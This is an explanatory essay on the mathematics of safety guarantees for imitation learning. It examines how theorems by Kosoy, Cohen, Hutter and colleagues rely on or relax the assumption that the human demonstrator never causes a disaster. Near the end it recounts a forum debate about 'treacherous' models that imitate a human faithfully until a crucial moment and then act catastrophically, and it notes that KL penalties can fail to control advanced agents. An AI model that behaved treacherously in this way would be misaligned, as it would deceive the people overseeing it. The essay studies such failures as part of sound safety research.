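# The safe-demonstrator assumption in imitation safety bounds

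## What an imitation guarantee promises and what it takes for granted

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from examples of someone doing it, instead of from hand-written rules or a score to maximize. A person may steer a robot arm by remote control, or do the job on video, and the system learns from the record (see the review *Foundation Models in Robotics*, 2026). In the most common method, behaviour cloning, engineers pair what the person saw with what the person did next, then adjust the system until it gives the recorded actions high probability. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) states that large-scale robot control today relies mainly on this method. The first stage of training for language models does too. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025)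 treats next-token prediction, in which a model learns to guess the next fragment of a text, as a special case of behaviour cloning.

Imitation is appealing partly because a system that does only what a person would do should be about as safe as the person. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a paper on getting useful work out of predictive models safely, credits imitation with safety benefits because the system tries only to produce the outputs of "safe humans". Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend imitating humans against six arguments that it could lead to human extinction. Several theorems make this intuition about safety exact by limiting how much more often the copy causes a disaster than the person would. They don't limit the person's own rate of causing disasters, so anyone who wants to call the copy safe has to assume something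 about that rate.

### A courier and her copy

Suppose a courier delivers parcels by van every morning, and her company records her rounds to train a system to drive the van as she would. The courier is the demonstrator (called the expert, mentor or advisor in some papers), and the system is the imitator. A history is everything the driver has seen and done since leaving the depot, in order. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after each possible history.

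The courier has a policy in this sense even though she could never write it down. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) gives the example of a travel agent who chooses restaurants for fussy clients. She varies her choices from night to night and picks by intuition, so she could not state the probabilities behind her choices, and the imitator has to infer them from what she picks.

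A bad event B is any set of histories that counts as a disaster. For the van, let B contain every round in which it hits a pedestrian, whether the mistake came in the last half second or twenty minutes earlier, with a wrong turn into a street full of schoolchildren. The human baseline, $P_{\text{human}}(B)$, is the probability that a round is in B if the courier drives the whole round, and $P_{\text{imitator}}(B)$ is the probability if the imitator drives it instead.

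### How far apart two drivers are

Comparing the drivers requires a measure of distance between two sets of probabilities. Take a single moment when a child is standing on the kerb and the light ahead turns amber. The courier brakes hard with probability 90%, slows down with probability 9% and drives on with probability 1%. For the imitator, the probabilities are 88%, 10% and 2%.

The total variation distance between the two drivers' action probabilities is the largest difference in the probability they give to any one event, where an event is a single action or a group of actions. Here that event is "does not brake hard", which has probability 10% for the courier and 12% for the imitator, so the distance is 0.02. Adding up the absolute differences for the individual actions and halving the total gives the same answer. The distance ranges from 0, when the two sets of probabilities are identical,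 to 1, when they have no outcome in common. It is a standard measure for imitation. For example, *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses it to compare how often the expert and the imitator end up in each situation and take each action there.

The same definition works for whole rounds. The probability of a round is the probability of the opening scene, times the driver's probability of the first action, times the probability of the town's response, and so on to the end. The factors that describe the town are the same for both drivers, provided that pedestrians and other cars react to what the van does and not to who is driving it. Cohen and colleagues call this condition fairness, and their strongest results depend on it. Under fairness, any difference between the two distributions over whole rounds comes from the driving.

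Now suppose the total variation distance between these two distributions is at most e. By the definition of the distance, no event at all can have probabilities that differ by more than e. B is an event. So

$$P_{\text{imitator}}(B) \le P_{\text{human}}(B) + e.$$

Another way to see the bound is to picture the two drivers setting out on the same morning in two copies of the town, with luck matched as closely as possible. On all but a fraction e of mornings the two rounds are identical, so the imitator hits someone only if the courier does. On the remaining mornings the rounds differ, and the bound allows for the imitator hitting someone every time. Rohatgi and colleagues state an inequality of this form for any score between 0 and 1. If a round scores 1 when nobody is hit and 0 otherwise, their inequality becomes the one above, with a related measure called the Hellinger distance in place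 of e.

The bound needs closeness over the whole round, which is much harder to achieve than closeness at a single moment. A lemma in *Sample Efficient Imitation Learning via Reward Function Trained in Advance* (2021) shows that the distance between two joint distributions is at most the distance over the first part plus the average distance over the second part given the first. Applying it decision by decision bounds the distance over the whole round by the sum of the average differences at each decision. If a round contains 1,000 decisions, an average difference of one in ten million per decision is enough to secure e = 10<sup>-4</sup>. The moment at the amber light, with its difference of 0.02, would add two hundred times that total if it came up on every round. This is one reason why, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns, low imitation error on recorded data does not guarantee success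 once the system acts for itself, since each action changes what it will face next.

### When the copy is the problem and when the courier is

If the courier hits a pedestrian on only one round in a million, and e is one in ten thousand, the bound on the imitator's risk is 10<sup>-6</sup> + 10<sup>-4</sup>, or 101 in a million. Imitation error accounts for 100 of those 101. The true risk may be far lower, because the imitator's departures from her driving may be harmless, and the bound does not distinguish harmless departures from deadly ones.

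A proof in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (2022) uses the extreme version of this case. The demonstrator stays forever in one state that has no safety cost. The imitator leaves that state with a small probability at each step, and every other state has the maximum cost, so all of the imitator's safety cost comes from errors in copying.

With a reckless courier, her own collisions make up most of the bound instead. Suppose she hits someone on one round in a thousand, and e is still one in ten thousand. The bound is now 1,100 collisions per million rounds, and 1,000 of those come from her own collision rate. The table shows the bound, in the same units, as imitation improves.

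| Imitation error e | Careful courier (1 per million) | Reckless courier (1,000 per million) |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>-4</sup> | 101 | 1,100 |
| 10<sup>-5</sup> | 11 | 1,010 |
| 10<sup>-6</sup> | 2 | 1,001 |
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 |

A hundredfold improvement in imitation cuts the bound about fiftyfold for the careful courier but only 9% for the reckless one, whose bound cannot fall below 1,000 in a million however close the imitation. Total variation distance limits the difference in both directions, so the imitator's risk is also at least $P_{\text{human}}(B) - e$. With the reckless courier and e = 10<sup>-4</sup>, that is 900 in a million, and closer imitation raises this minimum toward her own collision rate.

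Results on how imitation improves with data bear this out. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, consider a learner that picks the best-fitting policy from a finite list of N candidates, one of which is the demonstrator's own. After n recorded rounds, the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions over whole rounds is at most

$$\frac{2\ln(N/\delta)}{n},$$

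except with probability δ, which covers the chance that the recordings were misleading. With a million candidates and δ set at one in a million, this route to e = 10<sup>-4</sup> takes about 5.5 billion rounds, and every further tenfold cut in e takes a hundred times as many. A sharper bound in the same paper depends on how much the outcome varies under the demonstrator. For a rare collision that variance is tiny, and the number of rounds falls by orders of magnitude. Neither version gives the engineers any hold on the courier's own collision rate. More recordings drive e towards zero and leave the human baseline where it was.

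Even e may not shrink with more data. Rohatgi and colleagues show that if no candidate policy matches the courier, perhaps because she remembers yesterday's roadworks and the system has no memory, some error remains however much data is collected, and ordinary next-token training can make it grow with the length of the task. When Park and Levine trained simulated robots on 10,000 episodes of a block-moving task and on 50,000 from the same source, the larger set gave slightly but reliably worse performance. The same happened with models four times the size. Their demonstrations came from scripts designed to resemble human movement, and they measured success at the task, not distance from the demonstrator, so the result does not contradict the theorems. But it suggests that an engineer should not infer a small e from a large dataset.

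### The safe-demonstrator assumption

The inequality above is a relative guarantee: it limits the imitator's risk in terms of the human baseline. An absolute guarantee would limit that risk with a number alone, such as "at most two collisions in a million rounds". To get from one to the other takes a single extra premise, that the human baseline is itself no higher than some known small number h. Then

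$$P_{\text{imitator}}(B) \le h + e,$$

and both terms on the right are figures that someone can check against a target. This premise is the safe-demonstrator assumption. In its strictest form h is zero and the person never causes the disaster at all.

Most imitation theory doesn't need to assume a safe demonstrator, because it makes no claim about safety. Foster and colleagues stress that their expert is an arbitrary policy, which need not be a good one, and their learner aims only to do nearly as well. Cohen and colleagues' main result does concern disasters. It shows that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, it stays unlikely with their imitator, which they call "relatively" safe. The demonstrator can therefore pose some risk, which carries over to the imitator. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen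 and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that every demonstration is safe, and its proof that the learned behaviour is safe starts from that assumption.

The same distinction appears in railway regulation. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), a railway company may justify a significant change by comparing it with an existing reference system. The regulation defines a reference system as one "proven in use to have an acceptable safety level", so the company cannot assume the old system is safe. It may instead estimate the risk explicitly, without a comparison.

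Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) calls for safety principles under which authorised self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) describes the consultation on a draft. The section of the Act that sets this standard compares vehicles with a better class of driver than the average, but it contains no accident rate. This comparison is itself a small safe-demonstrator assumption, because someone still has to work out how often careful and competent drivers crash.

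A guarantee also needs premises besides the safe-demonstrator assumption. The town must treat both drivers alike, and the learner must be able to represent the courier's policy, or something very close to it. The system must also still be an imitator when it is deployed. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that leading language models are not pure imitators, because developers take a purely predictive model and train it further by reinforcement, which rewards results, with a penalty for straying from the original. A bound on the predictive model does not automatically cover the further-trained model. Engineers can at least work on these premises, which all concern the machine and its surroundings, whereas the safe-demonstrator assumption is a claim about people.

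For the courier, the claim depends on her rate of hitting people, which her company may not know. Suppose she has driven five thousand rounds without hitting anyone. We would expect that record if her rate were one in a million rounds, but it would also be more likely than not if her rate were one in ten thousand. For a disaster that no courier has ever caused, the company has no cases to count, and it is not obvious what other evidence it could use. Even if the company established a rate of one in a million and copied her perfectly, a fleet of copies driving ten million rounds a year would hit about ten people annually. One courier would need many thousands of years to do as much harm, so it is a fair question whether people who tolerate that rate in her should accept it from the fleet.

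## Theorems that require the human never to cause the disaster

Two results in the theory of safe learning show that a disaster will probably never happen, but only if the human's own chance of causing it is exactly zero. Both concern agents, which are programs that choose actions to collect reward, rather than pure imitators. Each agent can hand control to a person for one step at a time. The first treats the person's behaviour as evidence of which actions are safe. The second leaves it to the person to do things that nobody has done before.

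### Traps and delegation

Theorists usually judge a learning agent by its regret, the gap between its expected reward and the best policy's. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, begins with a world with two actions. One gives a reward of 1 every round. The other leads to what Kosoy calls a trap, a state where the reward is 0 forever, whatever the agent does next. In a second world the two actions swap roles, and an agent that doesn't know which world it is in has no safe way to find out. Whatever rule it follows, its regret grows in proportion to time in at least one of the two worlds.

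Much of the theory avoids this problem by assuming that the environment has no traps or by restarting the agent's score after each episode, so that an earlier disaster no longer counts. Agents designed to do well in broad classes of environments keep experimenting and, as Kosoy notes, eventually enter every trap they encounter. That is unacceptable for a spaceship or a surgical operation, unless the agent can experiment in a simulator that reproduces everything that matters about the real task.

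In Kosoy's setting, the agent on each round either acts directly or delegates to the demonstrator, whom Kosoy calls the advisor. When it delegates, the advisor acts, and the agent observes the action and its result. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, an algorithm that can ask for help either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. Kosoy's agent avoids this because it starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis specifies how the world responds to actions and how likely the advisor is to take each action in each state.

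Under every hypothesis on the list, the advisor must be "ε-sane". Write v(a|s) for the probability that the advisor takes action a in state s. The advisor is ε-sane if, in every state s,

1. v(a|s) = 0 for every action a that destroys long-term value, and
2. v(a|s) > ε for at least one action a that is optimal in the long run.

An action destroys long-term value if it lowers the best long-run reward anyone could expect from then on, as entering a trap does. Wasting an afternoon doesn't lower it.

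The second condition is weak. In a task without traps, an advisor who acts at random meets it, provided that ε is smaller than one divided by the number of actions. An earlier version of the idea appears in Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017), where "merely sane" refers to this weak requirement. The first condition is much stronger because it must hold without exception in every state, including states that the agent steered into before handing over control. For example, a courier who never has an accident on her own rounds might still have one if the system gave her the wheel in the middle of a skid.

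Requiring a perfect advisor also rules out some kinds of delay. The follow-up essay *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* considers a catastrophe that may strike at any time until somebody averts it. Every round of delay risks permanent loss, so an advisor who does anything short of the best thing to avert the catastrophe fails the first condition. The essay calls this unsatisfactory because people would like guarantees for an AI that can avert catastrophes its operator cannot. It then presents a less demanding variant. *New paper* (2019), an announcement by MIRI, the research institute where Kosoy was an associate, describes the variant as able to mitigate catastrophes that the advisor could not mitigate alone.

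### The safety check

Kosoy's agent works in intervals of a fixed number of rounds. At the start of each interval, it draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current beliefs, and plans to follow the best policy under that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether any surviving hypothesis gives the advisor zero probability of taking that action in that state. If one does, the agent delegates to the advisor; otherwise it acts. After each round, it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and drops any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

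The check works because the true hypothesis describes an advisor who never enters a trap. As long as the agent keeps that hypothesis, any action that passes the check is one the real advisor might take, so it cannot lead into a trap. The probability that the agent ever drops the true hypothesis is at most η(N − 1). The agent accepts this risk because otherwise it might keep delegating on account of very unlikely hypotheses.

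Suppose the courier's route passes an old bridge with an unreadable weight sign. Under hypothesis 1 the bridge is too weak for a loaded van, and she always takes the long way round. Under hypothesis 2 the bridge is sound, and she crosses it one morning in five. The agent starts with half its belief on each hypothesis and sets η at 1%. If it draws hypothesis 2 it plans to cross, but under hypothesis 1 the courier would never cross, so it delegates. If the bridge is weak, she goes round, and each delegated morning multiplies the odds of a sound bridge by 0.8. After 21 such mornings the agent drops hypothesis 2 and stops considering the bridge. If the bridge is sound, a single crossing by the courier eliminates hypothesis 1, and from then on the agent can cross every day.

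Because each delegation yields information in this way, Kosoy can limit their expected number to at most the order of ln N/(ηε). The final bounds depend on the agent's horizon, roughly the number of future rounds it cares about. If the horizon grows ten-thousandfold, and the designer adjusts η and the interval length to match, the bound on regret as a share of the possible reward falls to a tenth, while the number of delegations grows only about tenfold. So an agent can learn to act well in a world with fatal mistakes while rarely asking for help, provided its helper never makes a fatal mistake.

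### One slip in a billion

Now suppose the bridge is weak, but on one morning in 10<sup>9</sup> the courier is half asleep and drives onto it anyway. An accurate version of hypothesis 1 must give crossing a probability of 10<sup>-9</sup> instead of 0. The first condition has no tolerance, so she is no longer ε-sane and the theorem no longer applies to her.

The algorithm itself also goes wrong. On the first morning, it has a one-half chance of drawing hypothesis 2, in which case it plans to cross. The plan passes the check because the courier's probability of crossing is not zero under either hypothesis. It is 1/5 under hypothesis 2 and 10<sup>-9</sup> under hypothesis 1. The agent therefore drives onto the bridge without asking anyone. Its chance of disaster that morning is one half, which is 500 million times the courier's.

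A rare slip and an action the courier endorses both pass a check that requires only a positive probability. If the agent drops the hypothesis it was following partway through an interval, it fills the remaining rounds with actions that pass the check, chosen only by the order in which the program lists them. An agent that had ruled out every hypothesis except hypothesis 1, which is accurate, could therefore still cross a bridge it was certain would collapse.

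An obvious repair is to replace zero with a threshold, so that the agent acts only if every surviving hypothesis gives the courier at least, say, a 1% chance of doing the same. The slip then fails the check and the agent delegates to the courier. Over 21 delegated mornings, the probability that she drives onto the bridge herself is about 21 in a billion, which most people would accept. But the designer now has to know that her fatal slips are rarer than the threshold and that her best actions are more common. This requires an estimate of how often the human causes the disaster, which the zero-risk premise had made unnecessary. For some tasks, no threshold may work. If a surgeon makes a fatal slip in one operation in a thousand and tries the best available technique in one in ten thousand, any threshold low enough to allow the technique also allows the slip.

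### Planning for the worst likely world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, drop the assumption that the agent keeps meeting the same states. In a complex world almost nothing repeats exactly, so knowing what the courier did "in this state" helps little. Their agent has a countable list of world-models and a degree of belief in each. Each model gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward after any possible history. This is an idealization, because no computer could do the calculations for a rich list of models.

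A number β between 0 and 1 sets how pessimistic the agent is. At every step, the agent collects world-models, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. Suppose it assigns 90% probability to a world where the bridge is sound and 8% to one where the bridge is weak. With β = 0.85, it considers only the first world and crosses. With β = 0.95, it has to consider both, and it goes round because crossing earns no reward in the second.

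On its own, such an agent would explore very little, so Cohen and Hutter give it a demonstrator, called the mentor. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and calculates how much reward that mentor would collect in that world. If that reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor act. It also lets the mentor act if every policy available to it has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's own policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of the agent deferring to the mentor falls to zero.

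Their main safety result is the Probably Respecting Precedent theorem. Let E be an event that a computer could detect from the history, within the same limits on time and memory that define the agent's list of models. Nobody has to describe E to the agent, or even recognize E when it happens. Let μ be the true world, and w(μ) the agent's initial belief in it. Then

$$P(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}) \ge 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}.$$

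The proof uses a modified copy of the true world, μ<sub>E</sub>, which behaves exactly like μ until E happens and gives zero reward from then on. The constant c<sub>E</sub> is the agent's initial belief in the copy divided by its initial belief in the original. Until E happens, the two worlds make identical predictions, so the ratio of the agent's beliefs in them stays at c<sub>E</sub>. If β is high enough, the copy is always among the models the agent considers, and in the copy any action that causes E has zero value. The agent therefore takes a different action or defers to the mentor.

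That argument could fail if misleading evidence drove the agent's belief in the true world μ very low, because its belief in the copy would fall too and the agent might stop considering the copy. By Doob's martingale inequality, the probability that the agent's belief in μ ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. The bound follows from choosing c so that, at that level of belief, the agent is about to stop considering the copy.

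The denominator c<sub>E</sub>w(μ) is the agent's initial belief in the doctored copy. If that belief is one in 100,000, β = 0.99 gives a bound far below zero, which guarantees nothing. To be 99% sure that the agent will not be the first to cause E, the designer needs β = 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor act alone for a while beforehand can greatly raise w(μ). But this doesn't change c<sub>E</sub>, and the mentor could cause E during that time.

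This agent does better than Kosoy's when the courier has a one-in-a-billion chance of mistakenly driving onto the weak bridge. She sets a precedent only if she actually does it, so until then a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't do it either.

### What the mentor may still do

The theorem leaves one way for E to happen for the first time, which is for the mentor to choose the action. Cohen and Hutter are open about this. They conclude that E will probably never happen only on condition that the mentor won't cause it. Without that condition, the most that follows is

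$$P(E) \le P(\text{the mentor causes } E \text{ first}) + \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}.$$

The first term may not be small, even though the agent hands over less and less often. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of a handover tends to zero, but they do not bound the total number of handovers, and even a one-in-a-billion risk per handover adds up if the handovers never end.

Cohen and Hutter give a reason for trusting a mentor to avoid some kinds of failure that an overseer might miss. In many other schemes, a person watches the machine and steps in when it is about to do something terrible. They remark that this person may not recognize a sequence of actions that leads to a critical failure, because the failure is so complex, even if we would trust the same person not to cause it by accident. Suppose that entering thirty particular settings in order on a delivery van's computer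 would disable its brakes at speed. A courier supervising the system would not recognize the danger as it entered them, but she would never enter that sequence herself, even though she doesn't know it is dangerous.

This argument works well for disasters that take a long and unlikely series of steps. It doesn't help with a moment's inattention at a junction, which can kill someone without a long series of steps, or with a mentor who deliberately looks for the thirty settings. Even where it applies, it shows that the mentor's risk is small, not that it is zero, and nobody can estimate that risk from past cases if the disaster has no precedent.

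Another difficulty is that the mentor's risk in the inequality is not the human baseline. In an example from Cohen and Hutter, a mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which pays 1, and tails, which pays ½. An observer watches the choices, and E is the event that the observer becomes 99% certain that they favour heads. If the mentor makes every choice, E has only a small probability. When the agent is involved, it comes to favour heads however pessimistic it is, so E is certain to happen eventually.

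The precedent theorem still holds in this example. So if β is close enough to 1, the agent probably doesn't make the choice that completes E, and the mentor must make it instead. The agent helps bring the tally to one flip short of E, and then an ordinary flip by the mentor, harmless in any other history, completes it. This toy example involves no real disaster, but it shows that a person who rarely causes E alone can be almost certain to cause it when working with such an agent, so a good record of working alone is not enough to justify the premise.

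### When the mentor sets a precedent

If the mentor causes E and rewards continue, the agent loses its protection against E. The doctored world μ<sub>E</sub> predicted that rewards would stop, so the agent rules it out. Suppose the courier once mounts the pavement to get round a lorry, and nobody happens to be there. The system may still avoid pavements because its remaining models predict injuries, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it will.

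Some protection remains, because "the van mounts the pavement for a second time" is a different event that still has no precedent. That event has its own doctored world and its own constant, as do the third time, the fourth and so on. The agent's beliefs in all these worlds can't add up to more than 1, so they must shrink towards zero, and for any fixed β the bound eventually guarantees nothing. If the disaster ends everything, the remaining protection is irrelevant, because the first occurrence is already the whole loss.

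Cohen and Hutter also derive a corollary that they call "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do". As β approaches 1, it becomes nearly certain that the agent never takes an action to which the mentor gives probability zero. With a human mentor, this may rule out almost nothing, because a tired, distracted or angry person has some tiny chance of doing nearly anything the controls allow. Kosoy's check has the same weakness. Both rule out only actions the human would never take, so they accept anything the human might do, including by accident.

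Limiting how far the agent's probabilities may drift from the human's looks like a better rule, since it accounts for how rare an action is. A 2025 paper by Cohen and colleagues, named after the corollary, examines such a rule, the penalty for straying used in training language models. They show that the penalty no longer reliably controls an advanced agent if the agent has to stay close to a learned prediction of a trusted policy rather than the trusted policy itself.

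### Where a zero-risk premise fits

One reason to assume a perfect advisor is that it separates two questions: whether a machine can learn to avoid traps from someone who already avoids them, and how well real people avoid them. Kosoy's paper answers the first question for finite sets of hypotheses, states and actions. As far as Kosoy knew, nobody had previously proved a regret bound for an agent that relies on human help to avoid traps. MIRI concedes that the models make "many unrealistic simplifying assumptions" and presents them as a step towards human-in-the-loop learning systems with formal guarantees.

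The premise can also be literally true if the demonstrator is not a person. Cohen and Hutter allow the mentor to be "some known-safe policy we would like to improve". For example, a warehouse robot might have an old control program that moves it along fixed tracks and halts it whenever a person enters its area. Engineers can list and check every action that program could take, which they can't do for the courier. A learning agent could then look for faster routes and fall back on the old program when unsure. The engineers would still have to check that the fallback is safe in every state the agent might hand over, because halting is safe on a warehouse floor but could cause a fatal crash if a van did it on a level crossing.

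A theorem about a human demonstrator in a dangerous task is usable only if it allows for the person sometimes causing the disaster. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) allows for this by requiring only that the agent avoid catastrophe nearly as well as its mentor does.

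## Theorems that carry over a nonzero human risk

Even if a human demonstrator sometimes causes a disaster, a theorem can limit how much more often her imitator causes it. Cohen and colleagues proved such a limit in 2022 for tasks that cannot be restarted, whereas earlier theory on imitation, like much of the theory on reward-seeking agents, relied on episodes that restart. For example, a sales representative who emails potential clients cannot restart a relationship that has gone wrong. The imitator therefore learns while it acts. It asks the demonstrator to choose the action when it is unsure, and it asks less often as it learns.

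### An imitator that underestimates

The imitator starts with a list of models of the courier, each of which is a complete policy, and gives each model a starting weight. At every step it does the following:

1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the courier chose herself.
2. It ranks the models by weight and forms a top set. A model gets in if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it.
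3. For each available action, it finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives to that action, and it takes the action with that probability.
4. Those lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, θ, it hands the decision to the courier.

Suppose the top set contains two models when the light turns amber. Model 1, which is accurate, gives 90% to braking hard, 9% to slowing down and 1% to driving on. Model 2 gives 80%, 20% and 0%. The lowest figures for the three actions are 80%, 9% and 0%, which add up to 89%, so the imitator hands over with probability 11%. Counting the handovers, the van slows down with probability 9% + 11% × 9%, or 9.99%, and drives on with probability 0.11%.

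So the van drives on less often than it would with the courier at the wheel, and slows down 1.11 times as often. If the accurate model is in the top set, no action can become more than 1 + θ times as likely as it is under the courier. The imitator takes the minimum probability over that set, so its own probability of choosing an action can't exceed the courier's, and the handovers add at most θ times her probability.

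Two further results make the design useful. If the accurate model has starting weight w, it stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. And the expected sum of θ³ over the whole endless run is at most

$$s_\alpha = \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right),$$

where |A| is the number of available actions. An endless sum can stay finite only if its terms die away, so handovers become rare, although they may never stop.

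Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a simulated version of their travel agent, who picks restaurants for three clients. For each request she makes four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Each client wants each feature with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3<sup>12</sup> (about half a million) possible models of the agent. A client quits once the record of recommendations favours some wrong set of tastes over the right one by more than 100 to 1. At step 1,000 of one run, the models still in the top set assigned probabilities from 1/9 to 4/9 to a particular combination of features, so the imitator used the lowest, 1/9.

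Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, with α set at 10<sup>-14</sup>, the imitator asked the agent for help about 487 times per run, and no client ever quit. Clients make requests on three steps in eight, so the imitator asked for help on roughly 4% of requests. This result is encouraging, but the problem is small. With three clients per run, the experiment covers only 60 client relationships, too few to assess the risk of one-in-a-million losses, and the list of models included the true one by construction.

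### The theorem on unlikely events

The main theorem, which Cohen and colleagues call Preserving Unlikeliness, concerns any bad event B within the first t steps. Let h be the human baseline, and let E be the event that the accurate model never leaves the top set. If the fairness condition holds for both the world and the demonstrator, then

$$P_{\text{imitator}}(B \text{ and } E) \le \frac{t^2 s_\alpha}{\left(\ln\dfrac{t^2 s_\alpha}{27h} - 3\ln\ln\left(1 + \dfrac{t^{2/3}s_\alpha^{1/3}}{3h^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3}.$$

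The full risk also includes the cases where the accurate model drops out of the top set, so

$$P_{\text{imitator}}(B) \le (\text{the bound above}) + \frac{\alpha}{w}.$$

The bound doesn't require h to be zero, and the designer doesn't need to know h to build the imitator. The first term shrinks towards zero as h does. If the courier would never cause B, the imitator never causes it while E holds, so the strict premise of the earlier theorems is a special case. The α/w term remains even then, because it comes from the machine's beliefs about the courier, and she can't reduce it by being more careful.

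The first term shrinks slowly because the human baseline appears only inside a logarithm. A courier who is a million times safer therefore improves the bound only a little.

### How careful the courier would have to be

It helps to put numbers into the formula. The figures below are a calculation from the theorem and do not appear in the paper. Take the easiest case imaginable, with a single decision (t = 1), two available actions and an imitator that already gives the accurate model half its belief (w = 0.5). Set α = 0.1. Then

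$$s_\alpha = 2 \times 1000 \times (48 + 12) = 120{,}000.$$

For a courier with a baseline of 10<sup>-6</sup>, the formula gives a first term of about 28, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. At a baseline of 10<sup>-12</sup>, the first term is still about 5. It drops below 1 only when the baseline is under about 2 × 10<sup>-22</sup>, and reaches 0.1 when the baseline is around 5 × 10<sup>-48</sup>. In every case, the failure term adds 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

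A smaller α reduces the failure term but makes s<sub>α</sub> much larger. With α = 0.005, the failure term falls to 0.01, but s<sub>α</sub> rises to 960 million, and the first term drops below 1 only for baselines near 10<sup>-428</sup>. No human record could show that a baseline risk is below either threshold. Someone who made one decision every second since the Big Bang, with a risk of 2 × 10<sup>-22</sup> each time, would have about one chance in ten thousand of ever causing the disaster. Longer tasks lower both thresholds further.

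These numbers show that the proof is loose, not that the imitator is dangerous. In the single-decision case, a direct argument gives a much tighter bound. No action can be more than 1 + θ times as likely under the imitator as under the courier, and θ is at most 1, so the risk at most doubles. At the first step the accurate model is certain to be in the top set, because its weight is still 0.5 and α is only 0.1, so there is no failure term to add. A baseline risk of one in a million therefore becomes at most two in a million.

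The looseness comes from the way the proof handles bad luck. The limit on handovers holds only on average, and B might be an event that tends to happen exactly in those rare runs where the imitator keeps asking for help. If the imitator causes B with probability p while E holds, the average sum of θ³ within those runs could be as high as s<sub>α</sub>/p. Feeding this into the factors of 1 + θ gives

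$$h \ge p\,\exp\left(-\left(\frac{t^2 s_\alpha}{p}\right)^{1/3}\right),$$

and the theorem is a slightly weakened version of this inequality, solved for p. With one decision, the sum of θ³ obviously can't exceed 1. The proof uses 120,000 in its place.

The direct argument gives no useful bound once there are many handovers. If the query probabilities add up to 487, roughly their total in a run of the travel-agent simulation, then the factors of 1 + θ multiply to at least 2<sup>487</sup>, or more than 10<sup>146</sup>. The theorem does no better in this case. If the imitator starts with equal belief in all half a million models, s<sub>α</sub> is about 2 × 10<sup>50</sup>, and the bound is useful only if the agent's own risk of losing a client is around 1 divided by a number with 27 billion billion digits. No client left in any run, so the imitator evidently behaves much better than anyone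 can yet prove.

Cohen and colleagues wanted a theorem about tiny probabilities because most imitation theory caps the loss that any one event can cause. Under such a cap, a rise in risk from 1% to 2% is as serious as a rise from one in a billion to 1%, but they argue that the second rise is far worse. People put up with one-in-ten mishaps, but if a demonstrator almost never lets something happen, there may be an extremely good reason. In a world largely governed by humans, they write, "we keep most truly devastating events below even a 1% chance".

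This is a rough factual version of the safe-demonstrator assumption. They offer no data for it and don't say whether the 1% applies to a decision, a year or a century. A 1% baseline is also about twenty orders of magnitude too high for their own theorem to give a bound below 1, even for one decision between two actions.

### How much belief the right model gets

All of those figures assumed w = 0.5, which is optimistic. The imitator's list of models must include an accurate model of the demonstrator, and in a rich list that model may start with very little weight. Cohen and colleagues suggest setting α a few orders of magnitude below w, but they offer no general guidance on estimating w. If α is set this way, s<sub>α</sub> grows with the fourth power of 1/w, which they call a weakness of their approach.

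As with Cohen and Hutter's agent, letting the courier drive alone at first can raise w. If half the models confidently predict that she will turn left and half that she will turn right, a single turn nearly doubles the weight of each model that predicted correctly. But observation can't separate models that agree about everything she has done so far, so it can't rule out the worrying case of a model that predicts her perfectly until one crucial moment and is then disastrously wrong.

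This became a point of dispute when michaelcohen (2021) presented the result in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, on a forum for alignment researchers. Paul Christiano responded with a hard case that has N models of the human and N dangerous decisions. At each decision, all the remaining bad models could make the same catastrophic prediction. Vanessa Kosoy sketched an algorithm that limits the number of queries, at least for a human who behaves predictably. The limit depends on the ratio of the combined weight of the bad models to the weight of the accurate one. Christiano thought there was a significant chance that this ratio is 2<sup>100</sup> or more. Since all the weights add up to 1, that would make w smaller than 10<sup>-30</sup>.

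Cohen's best guess was that treacherous models should have less weight than honest ones. A treacherous model has to predict what the human would do and also compute when to depart from it, so the honest part alone ought to be simpler. Christiano replied that part of a program isn't always simpler to describe than the whole, because the shortest way to specify a good model of a person may be to run some other program that produces one. The exchange didn't settle the matter. If Christiano is right, α would have to be smaller than 10<sup>-30</sup> to bring the failure term below 1, even if the human had a perfect safety record.

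### Doing better than the courier, at a price

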